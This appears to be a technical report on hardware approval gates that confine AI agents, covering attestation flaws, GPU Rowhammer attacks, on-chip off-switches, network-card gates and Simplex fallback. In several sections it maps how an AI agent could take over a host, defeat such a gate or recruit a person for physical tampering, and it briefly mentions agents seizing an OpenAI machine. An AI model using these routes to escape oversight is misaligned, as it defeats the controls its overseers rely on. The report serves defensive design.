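### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Attestation shows which software is running but not where. In July 2026, SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported on research into "attested TLS", which combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The researchers showed that an attacker can divert a connection from the intended server to a compromised one without the client detecting it. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

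The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity and affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Contrast, from Edgeless Systems. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force is including formal verification in its standards for attested connections. This may remove errors from the protocols, but a correct proof about software would not establish which building the server is in.

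An approval gate can have the same problem. The validator's start-up sequence puts a hash of its public key into the report, so an attacker can't attach a different key to a genuine report. But the attacker can run the approved validator on another computer that has an interposer in it, and pass the card's messages to that computer. Everything in the report is then true, so the card sends *k* to the genuine validator, and the attacker reads *k* from the memory bus.

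Physical attacks are easier without a check on the machine's identity, because the attacker can prepare a server anywhere instead of having to enter the company's data centre.

The simplest defence is to make the network card accept only one processor. On SEV-SNP, engineers can store that chip's certificate on the card when they install the card. A cloud customer whose VMs move between machines needs a list of the provider's chips and has to trust the provider to keep it accurate. Neither method works if someone has stolen an accepted chip's attestation key, since the thief can then sign reports as that chip from anywhere.

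Measuring delays would not settle the question either, because attestation on SEV-SNP takes nearly 0.2 seconds, long enough for a signal to reach another continent and return.

### Whether physical attacks should count

AMD considers most of these attacks outside what SEV-SNP promises to prevent. In its reply to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), the company says it plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope. It gave the same reason for not fixing physical memory aliasing, the method behind Battering RAM.

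AMD doesn't apply the rule strictly. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different attack, in which someone with physical access could run code on the secure processor. AMD considers this attack outside its threat model too, but still released updates as an extra layer of defence. It probably treated the two attacks differently because firmware is easier to fix. Firmware can be corrected with an update, while adding the missing freshness protection requires a new memory design.

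De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, and the provider owns the building. They list three ways in which an attacker could get access:

- An employee, technician or contractor opens the server.
- Someone fits an interposer or swaps a memory module while the hardware is in transit.
- A government or a court compels the provider to give access.

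They also point out that DDRop needs one brief visit, after which the attacker does everything in software.

Both sides describe the technology accurately, and whose point matters more depends on who the gate is meant to stop. A company that runs its own servers and worries about its AI agent can accept AMD's limits, because the agent can't physically tamper with the hardware. A company that rents servers relies on the provider's staff, even with a valid attestation report. If a regulator or a foreign government wants proof of how the machine's owner uses it, the owner is the likely attacker, and SEV-SNP or TDX with today's memory is not enough.

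### Freshness and locked rooms

The original SGX's tree of authentication codes would detect a missing write, but its overhead becomes high for large memories. Processors move data in 64-byte blocks. If each node of the tree covers eight blocks or eight lower nodes, the overhead grows as follows.

| Protected memory | Blocks | Levels in the tree | Space for the tree and codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 64 | 2 | About 1 KB |
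| 256 MB | 4.2 million | 8 | About 70 MB |
| 512 GB | 8.6 billion | 11 | About 140 GB |

The processor can cache the most frequently used nodes, and wider nodes make the tree shallower, but programs that access scattered memory addresses still slow down.

*SecDDR* (2022) proposes a lower-overhead approach that protects the connection between the processor and the memory module. If the two ends authenticate and count their messages, they can detect when an interposer removes one. The memory modules need extra circuits, so a company can't add this protection to servers it already owns.

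An approval gate needs freshness for much less data than a whole server does. The list of permitted servers, the limits and the other rules might fill 1 MB, which a processor can hash in about a millisecond. The network card could store the hash of the current rules instead of the four-byte rule version. The validator would copy the rules, hash the copy, use that copy to make the decision and include the hash in the approval. If an interposer had brought back the list from 11:59, the hash would not match the one on the card, and the card would refuse the approval.

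This protects the rules but not *k*. An attacker who can read the validator's memory, as DDRop allows on TDX, can take *k* and write an approval with whatever hash the card requires. A better arrangement keeps *k* and the final check of the rules in a secure microcontroller that doesn't use the server's memory modules, and uses the confidential VM only to read large files.

Restricting physical access is the other main defence, and the only one available for most existing servers. Cages, cameras and a rule that two people must be present make it harder to tamper with a server secretly. They don't help if the interposer is already installed when the server arrives, so the company should also inspect the memory modules on delivery. An interposer on a separate board is fairly easy to see, but a module that someone has modified internally may look normal.

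### Which of these levels an AI system could gain

Ordinary application software can't carry out any of these attacks. An AI agent would first have to take control of the host, as agents did on one of OpenAI's machines in July 2026. On an unpatched AMD server, control of the hypervisor would be enough for BreakFAST, Staleus, StackWarp or Skyfall. Fabricked and Mior also need altered boot firmware, so the agent would have to get past any protection against changes to the server's firmware chip. The researchers have published code for several of the attacks, so an agent wouldn't have to rediscover those.

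The physical attacks require someone with access to the server. An agent might persuade or pay a person to carry one out. The $159 cost would hardly be an obstacle, but getting into a guarded data centre would be. A server that already contains an interposer is the likelier danger, because anyone who gains control of that host can use the interposer remotely.

| Attack | Level needed | Effect on a stored approval |
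|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Host, including boot firmware | Attacker can read and change it, or forge the validator's attestation |
| BreakFAST | Host | Attacker can read and change it, or forge the validator's attestation |
| Staleus | Host | Attacker can read and change it; keys made in the VM may be weak |
| Mior | Host, including boot firmware | Attacker can read and change it, or forge the validator's attestation |
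| StackWarp | Host | Attacker can steal an RSA signing key and forge approvals, or run code in the VM |
| Skyfall | Host | Attacker may read the key and then forge approvals |
| CacheWarp | Host | May return to an old value |
| WireTap | Physical | Attacker can forge an SGX validator's attestation |
| Battering RAM | Physical and host | Attacker can read and change it on SGX, or forge attestation on SEV-SNP |
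| TEE.fail | Physical and host | Attacker can steal keys and forge attestation |
| DDRop | Physical and host | May stay at an old value; on TDX, attacker can also read it or forge attestation |
| Diverted attestation | Control of the connection and of a second, compromised machine | The card may send its key to the wrong machine |

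## Approval gates inside AI accelerators

The agent and an AI validator both do most of their computing on an accelerator, a chip designed for the large matrix multiplications that AI models perform. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). A confidential VM on the main processor does not by itself protect data that moves to the GPU, so the GPU needs its own protection. The GPU could also enforce the approval requirement.

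An accelerator can gate three things, none of which fits the 2 GB transfer well.

| What the chip can gate | How | Effect on the 2 GB transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it computes | It stops without a current licence | Stops the agent's model altogether, but not this one upload |
| Which code it loads | It starts only signed code | None, if someone has approved the agent's model |
| What leaves it | It encrypts its output for one recipient | None, because the file never passes through the GPU |

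The file goes from the host's memory to the network card. The GPU produces only the agent's decision to send it, as a short series of numbers that software on the main processor turns into text and then into a request. The GPU's circuits process those numbers the same way whether they encode an upload request or a poem. Even the general type of job can be hard to recognise. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that when many accelerators share a job, each one may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications.

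An accelerator therefore can't replace the validator. It can protect a validator that runs on it, or cut off an agent's computing.

### Nvidia's confidential computing

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100, a Hopper-generation chip. The company publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the design from patents, driver code and intercepted messages.

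The H100 contains several small security processors. One checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware of another, the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the chip. A third, called SEC2, appears to set up a protected region of GPU memory and sign attestation reports. The host cannot read or write the protected region. Once a program on the GPU uses this region, the hardware blocks the program from all other memory. Only the chip's copy engines can move data out, and they encrypt it on the way.

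If the validator is an AI model on such a GPU, it reads the 2 GB file as follows:

1. The GPU driver in the confidential VM and the GSP agree on a secret. From it they derive 44 keys for different types of traffic.
2. The VM checks the GPU's attestation report against Nvidia's list of approved firmware. Programs can run on the GPU only after this check succeeds.
3. The driver encrypts the file piece by piece and puts it in a buffer that the host can also read.
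4. A copy engine fetches each piece, checks its authentication tag and decrypts it into the protected region.
5. The model reads the file, and a copy engine encrypts the model's answer for the VM.

Both ends of the connection count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so an old message fails its check if it is sent again. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this as the defence against replay.

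Data in the H100's own memory is unencrypted. This is less of a weakness than it would be in a server's main memory, because the H100's memory chips are in the same package as its processor, with no socket for an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package and would probably ruin the chip. Nvidia's threat model for the feature excludes such attacks.

The host can normally access the GPU's control registers as well. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's main register space, with confidential mode off and then on. The share that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02% (1,042 positions). Nvidia does not document those positions, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them is dangerous.

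The team also found that the driver encrypts its commands to the GSP but leaves the queue's bookkeeping data unencrypted. An attacker on the host could change that data to repeat, reorder or drop commands. This is probably tolerable for an approval gate, since a repeated command doesn't produce a second valid approval if the network card has already used the nonce. The team could not assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because Nvidia's software for it is closed-source.

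### What the GPU still relies on

The larger weakness is the main processor. Nvidia's feature works only with a confidential VM, running on Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and that VM holds the keys and configures the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the VM with BreakFAST or StackWarp therefore also gets the GPU's protected data. Stealing the processor's keys, as TEE.fail does, can undermine the GPU's attestation.

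The signature check covers only Nvidia's firmware, and the GPU runs any program that the VM submits. So a company that wants only one approved model on the GPU has to enforce that rule in the VM, for example by including the model's hash in the measured start-up image.

Later generations extend the protection to more chips. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, one VM can use eight Hopper GPUs, but the GPUs exchange data over unencrypted links. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts those links. With a suitable main processor, it can also access the VM's memory directly, without the shared buffer. The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production and combines 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in one rack. Nvidia says its third-generation confidential computing covers the whole rack.

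### How much speed it costs

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two language models on a rented H100 with confidential mode off and on. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 15.0% and 17.5%. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it calculates them relative to the slower confidential mode. The wait for the first piece of output grew by 22% and 28%.

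Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found much smaller losses on Nvidia's B200 after tuning the software.

| Workload | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| H100, 7-billion-parameter model | 15.0% |
| H100, 30-billion-parameter model | 17.5% |
| B200, one GPU, tuned | Under 1% |
| B200, four GPUs, tuned | About 1.5% |
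| B200, eight GPUs, tuned | About 3% |
| B200, common software without tuning | 30–40% |
| B200, training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Most of the avoidable slowdown in confidential mode comes from the main processor sending the GPU many small jobs, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer to submit. In one test, a step with 181 jobs took 2.6 milliseconds normally and 6.4 in confidential mode. When the software recorded all the jobs once and submitted them as a single unit, the difference shrank to 4%. Encrypted traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid, which explains the larger slowdown in training.

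Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing a small slowdown, but they compared the two modes on the same machine and published unfavorable results too. Neither study tested whether the protection works, and Wang and colleagues had Secure Boot switched off. Speed is unlikely to determine whether a validator should use the protection, since a 28% delay would add only about half a second to a two-second response.

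### From a GPU program to control of the host

Confidential mode protects a GPU program from the host. A Rowhammer attack on a GPU comes from a GPU program instead, and needs only application-level privileges. An agent allowed to run its own GPU code could therefore start the attack without first compromising any part of the system.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar showed in *GPUHammer* (2025) that Rowhammer also works on a GPU's memory. They used it to reduce the accuracy of AI models stored in the GDDR6 memory of an RTX A6000, a workstation card. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Nvidia advised owners to turn on error-correcting code (ECC).

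Two attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, gained read and write access to the main processor's memory. Schneier notes that this requires the IOMMU to be off, as it is by default on many machines.

GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, started with an ordinary GPU program on an A6000 and ended with root on the host:

1. The program fills the area where the driver keeps the GPU's page tables, so that the driver has to put the next table among ordinary data.
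2. It frees a piece of memory with a known weak bit at the moment when the driver needs space, and the new page table goes there.
3. It accesses the neighbouring rows until the weak bit flips. One entry in the table now points to a different page, which the program also owns.
4. It frees that page and gets the driver to put another page table in it. The program can now edit its own page table and reach all of the GPU's memory.
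5. It changes an entry to point to the main processor's memory. The IOMMU allows access only to the driver's own buffers, including a queue of messages from the GSP.
6. It writes a false message length into the queue. The driver copies 17 blocks into a space for 16, and the extra block overwrites pointers in the kernel.
7. The driver then uses those pointers to write four bytes at an address of the attacker's choice, which is enough to give the program root.

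The IOMMU worked as intended, but the driver used a length from the GPU without checking it. The team found dozens of places where the driver handles the GPU's data this way, and recommends checking every such value.

With root, the agent has the powers of any host attacker, but a latch on the network card is still out of its reach.

A validator on the same GPU is vulnerable even earlier, after step 4. In one demonstration, the team changed a single instruction in a mathematics library that many AI programs use. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their speed changed by less than 7%. If this happened to a validator's model, the validator's decisions would be worthless, but its approvals would still have valid tags.

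For this attack, the team assumed that ECC was off and that the attacker could learn some kernel addresses by other means. The first assumption is realistic, since two cloud providers rented out such cards with ECC off by default. ECC takes up 6.25% of the card's memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. The paper lists the effect of confidential mode on the attack as unknown.

The team told Nvidia about GPUBreach in November 2025, and Nvidia replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer.

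### When error correction fails

Turning on error-correcting code (ECC) was good advice until August 2026. On these cards, ECC can correct one wrong bit in every 16 bytes and detect two wrong bits, and earlier attacks flipped too few bits to get past it.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that flips many more bits. A defence in GPU memory detects rows with unusually heavy use and refreshes their neighbours. Earlier attacks used decoy rows to divert this defence, but spent as much time on the decoys as on the rows next to the target. GPUThor concentrates on the rows next to the target and switches to the decoys when the defence is about to act. All the counts below are for the A6000 with ECC off.

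| Attack | Flipped bits per GB | Works with ECC on? | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | No | Damage to AI models on the GPU |
| GeForge | 18 | No | Host control, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | No | Host control, even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | No | Host control, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes | Host control, in rare cases even with the IOMMU on |

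With ECC on, a search of four memory banks on an A6000 produced 94 errors that the code detected and one that it missed, in which three bits in the same 16 bytes had flipped. The code treated this as a single-bit error and flipped a fourth bit, so the GPU kept running with wrong data. That one location was enough to gain root on the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

An attacker can also exploit detected errors. The GPU shuts down after such an error, but its programs keep running for up to 10 milliseconds, and the final steps of the attack take less than one millisecond. This version works only when the IOMMU is off. On the A6000, finding suitable bits takes about four days, and the attack itself then takes less than two minutes.

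The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports a takeover on four models of card with error correction (ECC) on. The GPUThor paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The other three cards were in a cloud whose provider did not let the team turn ECC on. In its August 21 notice, Nvidia advises owners to use ECC and the IOMMU together, monitor memory errors and restrict untrusted programs. The Next Web also reports that a complete fix requires new hardware and that the researchers planned to release the attack code on November 15.

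The team found no bit flips on the cards it tested with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type in the H100 and most other data-centre accelerators. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because ECC also seemed sufficient for about a year. A company that lets an agent run GPU code on a workstation card should put the validator on another machine, not just on a second GPU in the same one, because the attacker gains root on the host.

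### Thousands of off-switches

Confidential mode lets a GPU's user keep the host out. Some researchers want accelerators that also stop their owner from using them without permission. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip. Each block controls a small but necessary circuit, such as a switch that sends data left or right, and works through the following cycle:

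1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and its circuit does not work.
2. The block draws a random 128-bit nonce, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser agrees, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring. If the licence is valid, the block raises its allowance.
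5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the circuit stops until a new licence arrives.

In this report's terms, the authoriser is the validator, the licence is the approval, and the block is the enforcement point. But the licence contains no digest of an action, so it lets the machine keep working whatever the work is for, as one of Cider's tickets does.

Putting thousands of security blocks on a chip, instead of one, means that an attacker with a laser or a circuit-editing tool has to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits they control, and repeat the work on every chip. Petrie suggests putting the security transistors right next to those circuits and varying the timing of the checks, so that one voltage fault can't hit all the blocks at the right moment. The aim is to stop a covert billion-dollar project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips.

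The blocks take up little chip area. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, and the rest of the block adds little. Ten thousand blocks would have about 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Issuing the licences could be harder. If each of 100,000 chips had 10,000 blocks, and every block needed one licence a day, the authoriser would have to sign about 11,600 licences a second. Large hardware security modules could do this, but they would have to run constantly.

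Having many blocks also doesn't help against a flaw that they all share, such as a design error or a broken signature scheme. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several types of block. One type would use a shared AES key instead of signatures. Another would use no cryptography, only 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows. Each licence would reveal 50 of these bits, at positions the block picks at random. After 100 licences, an attacker who had recorded them all would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 for a new licence. At one guess a second, trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take just over a year.

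The paper describes a design but reports no working chip. Its estimate of chip area is credible because the circuits are standard. Its central claim, that an attacker can't disable thousands of blocks at an acceptable cost, needs to be tested on a real chip.

### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would check both whether an accelerator has a licence and what it does. Petrie and Aarne wrote their design study of flexHEG for ARIA, a British research funding agency. The system has two main parts.

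The guarantee processor is a small, separate chip or circuit that monitors the accelerator and applies rules to its work. It could monitor the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic or power use. A rule might limit the total computing in a training run, or let the accelerator exchange data only with certain other accelerators. The processor can sign a statement that the work met the rules, so the owner can prove compliance without revealing the model. It can also block work that breaks the rules. Changing the rules requires the consent of parties named in advance.

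The processor could check the accelerator's arithmetic by repeating a sample of it. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the processor powerful enough to redo the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip.

The secure enclosure keeps people away from both chips. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it, which is enough if inspectors visit and a delay in discovering the tampering does no great harm. A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts on its own, using sensors that measure the electrical properties of a fine conductive mesh in its walls. If someone drills through the mesh, the readings change, and the enclosure erases its keys or destroys the accelerator, for instance by discharging a capacitor into it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the machine has no power.

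Cooling makes AI chips difficult to enclose, because a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat and air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's walls to remove it. One enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one for each chip, but a rack has more parts, so failures are more frequent, and every repair means opening the enclosure.

| Version | What changes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
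|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | New code for processors already on the accelerator | Quickest of the three | Needs the maker's signature; a well-timed voltage fault may get unsigned code past the check |
| Retrofit | A separate part in an existing machine | Works with accelerators already in use | Easier to disconnect or deceive |
| Integrated | A new circuit on the chip or board | Hardest to remove | Takes years and needs the maker's help |

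A retrofit could also replace the network card, where the guarantee processor would see all the data that enters or leaves the machine.

For the integrated version, Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would become too weak for the most advanced AI work another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a maker began in December 2026, the process would end between mid-2030 and late 2034. The estimate for changing the designs is a rough guess, and the estimate for older chips assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing at its recent pace. Slower growth would keep old chips relevant for longer.

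This fits badly with the study's goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, which only firmware or a retrofit could have come close to meeting. The study mentions a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use. Power use is hard to fake without changing the hardware and can help identify the type of work, but it can't be used to tell whether an agent is uploading a confidential file.

### Whether a built-in stop is a weakness

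Chip makers object that building a stop mechanism into a chip creates a vulnerability. An attacker who gained control of it could shut down hospitals, banks or an army's computers, and the owners could not remove it. The concern is reasonable, because protecting the mechanism from hostile owners makes it harder for any owner to remove.

Petrie accepts part of this. One stated goal of the off-switch design is to prevent anyone from using the blocks to stop legitimate work, steal data or interfere with calculations. The design also rules out one version of the attack, because it has no "off" command to forge. Someone who stole the signing key could keep unauthorised chips running but could not switch off anyone else's.

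To stop the chips, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key or cut the connection to the authoriser. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with emergency delivery by satellite or on a physical storage device, in case the connection is cut. Encrypted backups in several countries or regions would protect against loss of the key. To protect against theft of the key, signing would require several independent parties to cooperate, and different batches of chips would have different keys.

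Some of these measures conflict. If any three of five parties can sign, a thief needs three shares of the key, but losing three shares disables the chips for good, because the public key is part of their wiring. Requiring only two signatures makes that loss less likely but theft easier. Longer licences keep chips running through longer outages, but let a stolen chip run for longer.

Petrie and Aarne respond to the fear of hidden functions by proposing that the guarantee processor's design be public and that inspectors take random chips apart to compare them with it. Three processors from different makers could also vote on each decision, so that one with a hidden flaw could not decide alone.

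These replies address concerns about thieves and saboteurs fairly well. They can't reassure an owner who distrusts the authoriser, because the system is designed to let the authoriser refuse a licence. The objection is strongest when a foreign government holds the keys. It is much weaker when a company installs the gate to control its own agents, since the company can issue the licences itself.

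## Network cards and device controllers as gates

The 2 GB file has to pass through a network card to leave the machine, although it never passes through the GPU. Even if the agent renames the file, compresses it or sends it from another program, the bytes still go through the card. A check on the card therefore meets Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always be invoked, provided the machine has no other exit.

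An ordinary network card sends whatever the host's driver gives it. A programmable card, called a SmartNIC or data processing unit (DPU), has its own processors and memory and can apply rules before sending anything. *SADRA* (2026), a design for controlling access to resources that servers share over a network, uses such cards because they handle every remote request and host software cannot change their checks. Checks that run as fixed circuits also take a predictable time, however busy the host is.

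### Who controls the card

Nvidia's BlueField-3 is almost a small server. According to *SkimROOT* (2025), it has 16 Arm cores, 32 GB of memory and 128 GB of storage, runs Ubuntu Linux, and connects to the network at 400 gigabits a second. Unlike most network cards, it could hold the whole 2 GB file.

Whether it can act as a gate depends on its settings. Nvidia's *Modes of Operation* describes three current modes.

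| Mode | What controls the traffic | What the host can do to the card |
|---|---|---|
| NIC mode | The host | Use it as an ordinary network card |
| DPU mode | The card's Arm cores | Update its firmware and change its mode |
| Zero-trust mode | The card's Arm cores | Send and receive through it, but not manage it |

In DPU mode, the card blocks the host's traffic at start-up until the Arm cores have loaded a virtual switch, the software that directs packets. After that it allows traffic by default, so a company building a gate has to replace the default with a rule that blocks everything.

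DPU mode stops an attacker who controls only an application, but not one who controls the host. An attacker with control of the host can switch a BlueField-3 to NIC mode by running one command and then resetting the card. The card's own operating system then doesn't start, so the approval check doesn't run, but the network connection still works.

Zero-trust mode closes this route. It can stop the host from flashing the card's firmware, taking ownership of a port or using RShim, an interface for loading software onto the card. The operator can set each restriction separately, so forgetting one may leave a gap. According to Nvidia's *mlxprivhost*, most restrictions take effect immediately, but a change to RShim needs a power cycle.

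The card still accepts commands from its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer for remote administration. Nvidia's manual lists the commands for switching the card to NIC mode through the BMC. They require the BMC's password, which the company must keep off any machine the agent can reach.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, separates the host from its network cards more thoroughly. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, Nitro cards handle all access to the outside network, even when a customer controls the whole main processor. The keys for network and storage encryption exist in readable form only in the cards' memory, and the cards' control firmware accepts only signed updates. A security chip on the main board also prevents the main processors from rewriting the server's firmware. At each start, the chip holds the processors in reset until the main Nitro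 card has checked that firmware.

The main card never opens a connection to AWS's management network. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the card waits for authenticated commands and sends even its performance figures only when another system requests them. Any attempt by the card to open a connection therefore indicates a bug or a break-in and raises an alarm.

AWS has proved that the code that reads these commands has no memory-safety errors, the kind of bug that lets a malformed message overwrite other data. The proof doesn't show that the card always makes the right decision. *SADRA* cites both Nitro and BlueField as examples of security functions beyond the host's control, but the detailed case for their isolation comes from their makers. AWS's customers can't install their own approval check on a Nitro card, so BlueField is the more practical starting point for a company's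 own gate.

### Nvidia's tools for policing agents

Nvidia was promoting BlueField as a safeguard for AI agents by April 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In May 2026 it described three tools for the newer BlueField-4. DOCA Flow filters network traffic, DOCA Vault checks each request to open, read or write a file, and DOCA Argus reads parts of the host's memory to find out which programs are running. Nvidia says the card can enforce network and file rules at up to 800 gigabits a second.

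Nvidia also says that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass these rules from a compromised host. That is plausible for a rule about a whole machine, such as "nothing on this server may read the payroll folder". A rule about one program is weaker, because Vault relies on Argus to identify the program making the request, and Argus reads this from the kernel's records in the host's memory. An attacker who controls the kernel could presumably edit those records to make the agent look like the payroll program.

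An approval that contains a digest of the action avoids this problem, because the card doesn't need to know which program submitted it.

### Holding the transfer

A company could build such a gate on a BlueField card in zero-trust mode. The transfer would then go as follows:

1. The card blocks all outgoing traffic from the host, except messages to a gateway program on its Arm cores.
2. Software on the host sends the gateway the file, the destination and the validator's 92-byte approval.
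3. The gateway copies the file into the card's memory, where the host can't change it.
4. It checks the approval against the copy and saves the counter.
5. It opens an encrypted connection to the server and sends the copy.

A simpler design would skip the copy and add a firewall rule that lets the host connect to the approved server for 30 seconds. The card's switching circuits could apply that rule at full speed. But the rule wouldn't check which file the host sends, so the agent could send the customer database over the same connection.

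The gateway has to encrypt the connection itself. If the host encrypted it, the card would receive ciphertext that it could not compare with the digest.

### How much delay the check adds

Sending 2 GB, or 16 gigabits, at 100 gigabits a second takes 0.16 seconds. Suppose the card checks a tag in 5 microseconds, as Caliptra's hardware could, and takes 100 microseconds (a rough assumption) to save the counter in permanent storage.

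| | 2 GB file | 1,000-byte request |
|---|---|---|
| Time to send | 0.16 s | 0.08 µs |
| Checking the tag | 0.003% of the sending time | 62.5 times the sending time |
| Saving the counter | 0.06% of the sending time | 1,250 times the sending time |

For the file, hashing takes much longer than either step. If one Arm core can hash 2 GB a second, hashing the file on one core takes a second, about six times as long as sending it. Splitting the file into 64 KB pieces lets several cores work at once, and seven would keep up with the link. At the card's full 400 gigabits a second, the gateway would need 25 cores, more than the card has.

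For small requests, saving the counter limits the card to 10,000 approvals a second. The card can avoid most of these writes by reserving values in advance. For example, it saves 2,000 as the highest value, then accepts 1,001 to 2,000 while tracking the current value in its working memory. If the power fails at 1,400, the card restarts at 2,000. No approval can work twice, but the validator has to reissue any approvals from 1,401 to 2,000 that it had already sent.

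The tag check alone still limits the card to 200,000 requests a second, while the link could carry 12.5 million. Approving requests in lists of 1,000 would take only one 5-microsecond check per list, but the first request would have to wait for the list to fill. *TurboRetry* (2026), which uses BlueField-3 cards against floods of connection requests, also notes that it is difficult to combine low delay with high throughput on these cards. An AI validator that takes two seconds to decide would add far more delay than any of this.

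### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne's "interlock" version of flexHEG applies the same idea to accelerators. Its guarantee processor, which checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules, sits on the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator. The processor can treat the accelerator as a black box and doesn't have to rely on its reports.

The closer the interlock is to the computing circuits, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimated the computation needed to encrypt that data on an H100, at about 75 operations per byte.

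| Path | Data per second | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its own memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| Direct links to other accelerators (NVLink) | 900 GB | 3% |
| Connection towards the wider network (PCIe) | 128 GB | 0.5% |

The network controller is on the slowest of these paths, and a company can replace it without redesigning the accelerator. Amazon already fits its own network cards in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest turning the network controller into the interlock. They expect this to be expensive for large cloud companies, which have their own hardware for managing and encrypting traffic.

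The interlocks form an encrypted cluster before a job starts:

1. The operator declares which machines will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority for permission to send to its recipients. The authority returns a signed approval with their public keys.
3. Each processor generates a random session key and encrypts a copy for every approved recipient.
4. The recipients decrypt the key and can check the sender's approval as well.
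5. The interlocks load the keys into their encryption circuits, and data starts to flow.

The validator is the authority here, and the approval covers a group of machines. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that such a system could limit how many accelerators work together. An agent could still send the 2 GB file to another machine in the group, but a server outside the group would receive encrypted data and have no key to read it.

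Each sender uses one key for all its recipients, because AI jobs often send the same data to many machines. If 1,000 machines all exchange data, an attacker who breaks into one interlock gets the session keys of the other 999 and can read or forge their messages. Petrie and Aarne propose that each sender occasionally sign a hash of its recent messages with its private key. The signatures would expose forgeries only after the fact and would not prevent eavesdropping.

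### Storage controllers

A storage controller can hold back a deletion or an overwrite in the same way. With Vault, the BlueField card presents network storage to the host as if it were a local drive, so each file request goes through the card before it reaches the storage. The card can also stop the 2 GB transfer earlier, because an agent can't send a confidential file that it can't open.

The controller has to identify which file a request concerns. An ordinary drive receives commands such as "write these 4 KB to block 81,920", which don't show whether the block belongs to a backup or a temporary file. Vault works with files, but this also has a limit. Lockwood, who helped design a related system for the storage company VAST, points out that Nvidia's BlueField-4 storage platform supports only file storage, not the object storage that many cloud applications use and that an agent might also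 have access to.

The Nitro security chip is a simpler storage gate already in wide use. It covers only firmware and similar settings, and the main processor cannot request an exception.

### When refusing is dangerous

A gate on a network card can safely refuse to send a file, but a gate that refuses every command to a flying aircraft will crash it. The Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, therefore adds a safe fallback. A complex controller that nobody has fully verified normally runs the machine. A decision module monitors the machine's state and hands control to a simple, verified safety controller if the machine comes close to danger.

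*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes two ways to decide when to switch to the safety controller. One uses a linear model of the machine, *ẋ* = *Ax* + *Bu*, where *x* is the state (such as position and speed), *u* is the command, and *A* and *B* are fixed matrices. The designer finds a matrix *P* such that the safety controller can recover from any state with *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1. These states form an ellipsoid, and the decision module switches when the machine's state approaches the surface of this ellipsoid.

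The other method checks whether the safety controller could still recover if the complex controller ran for one more interval. For example, a warehouse cart might move at 2 metres a second, brake or accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and receive a command every 20 milliseconds. In the worst case, the complex controller spends the next interval accelerating. The cart travels 0.04 metres, reaches 2.04 metres a second and needs another 1.04 metres to stop. The decision module must therefore take over while the nearest obstacle is at least 1.08 metres away.

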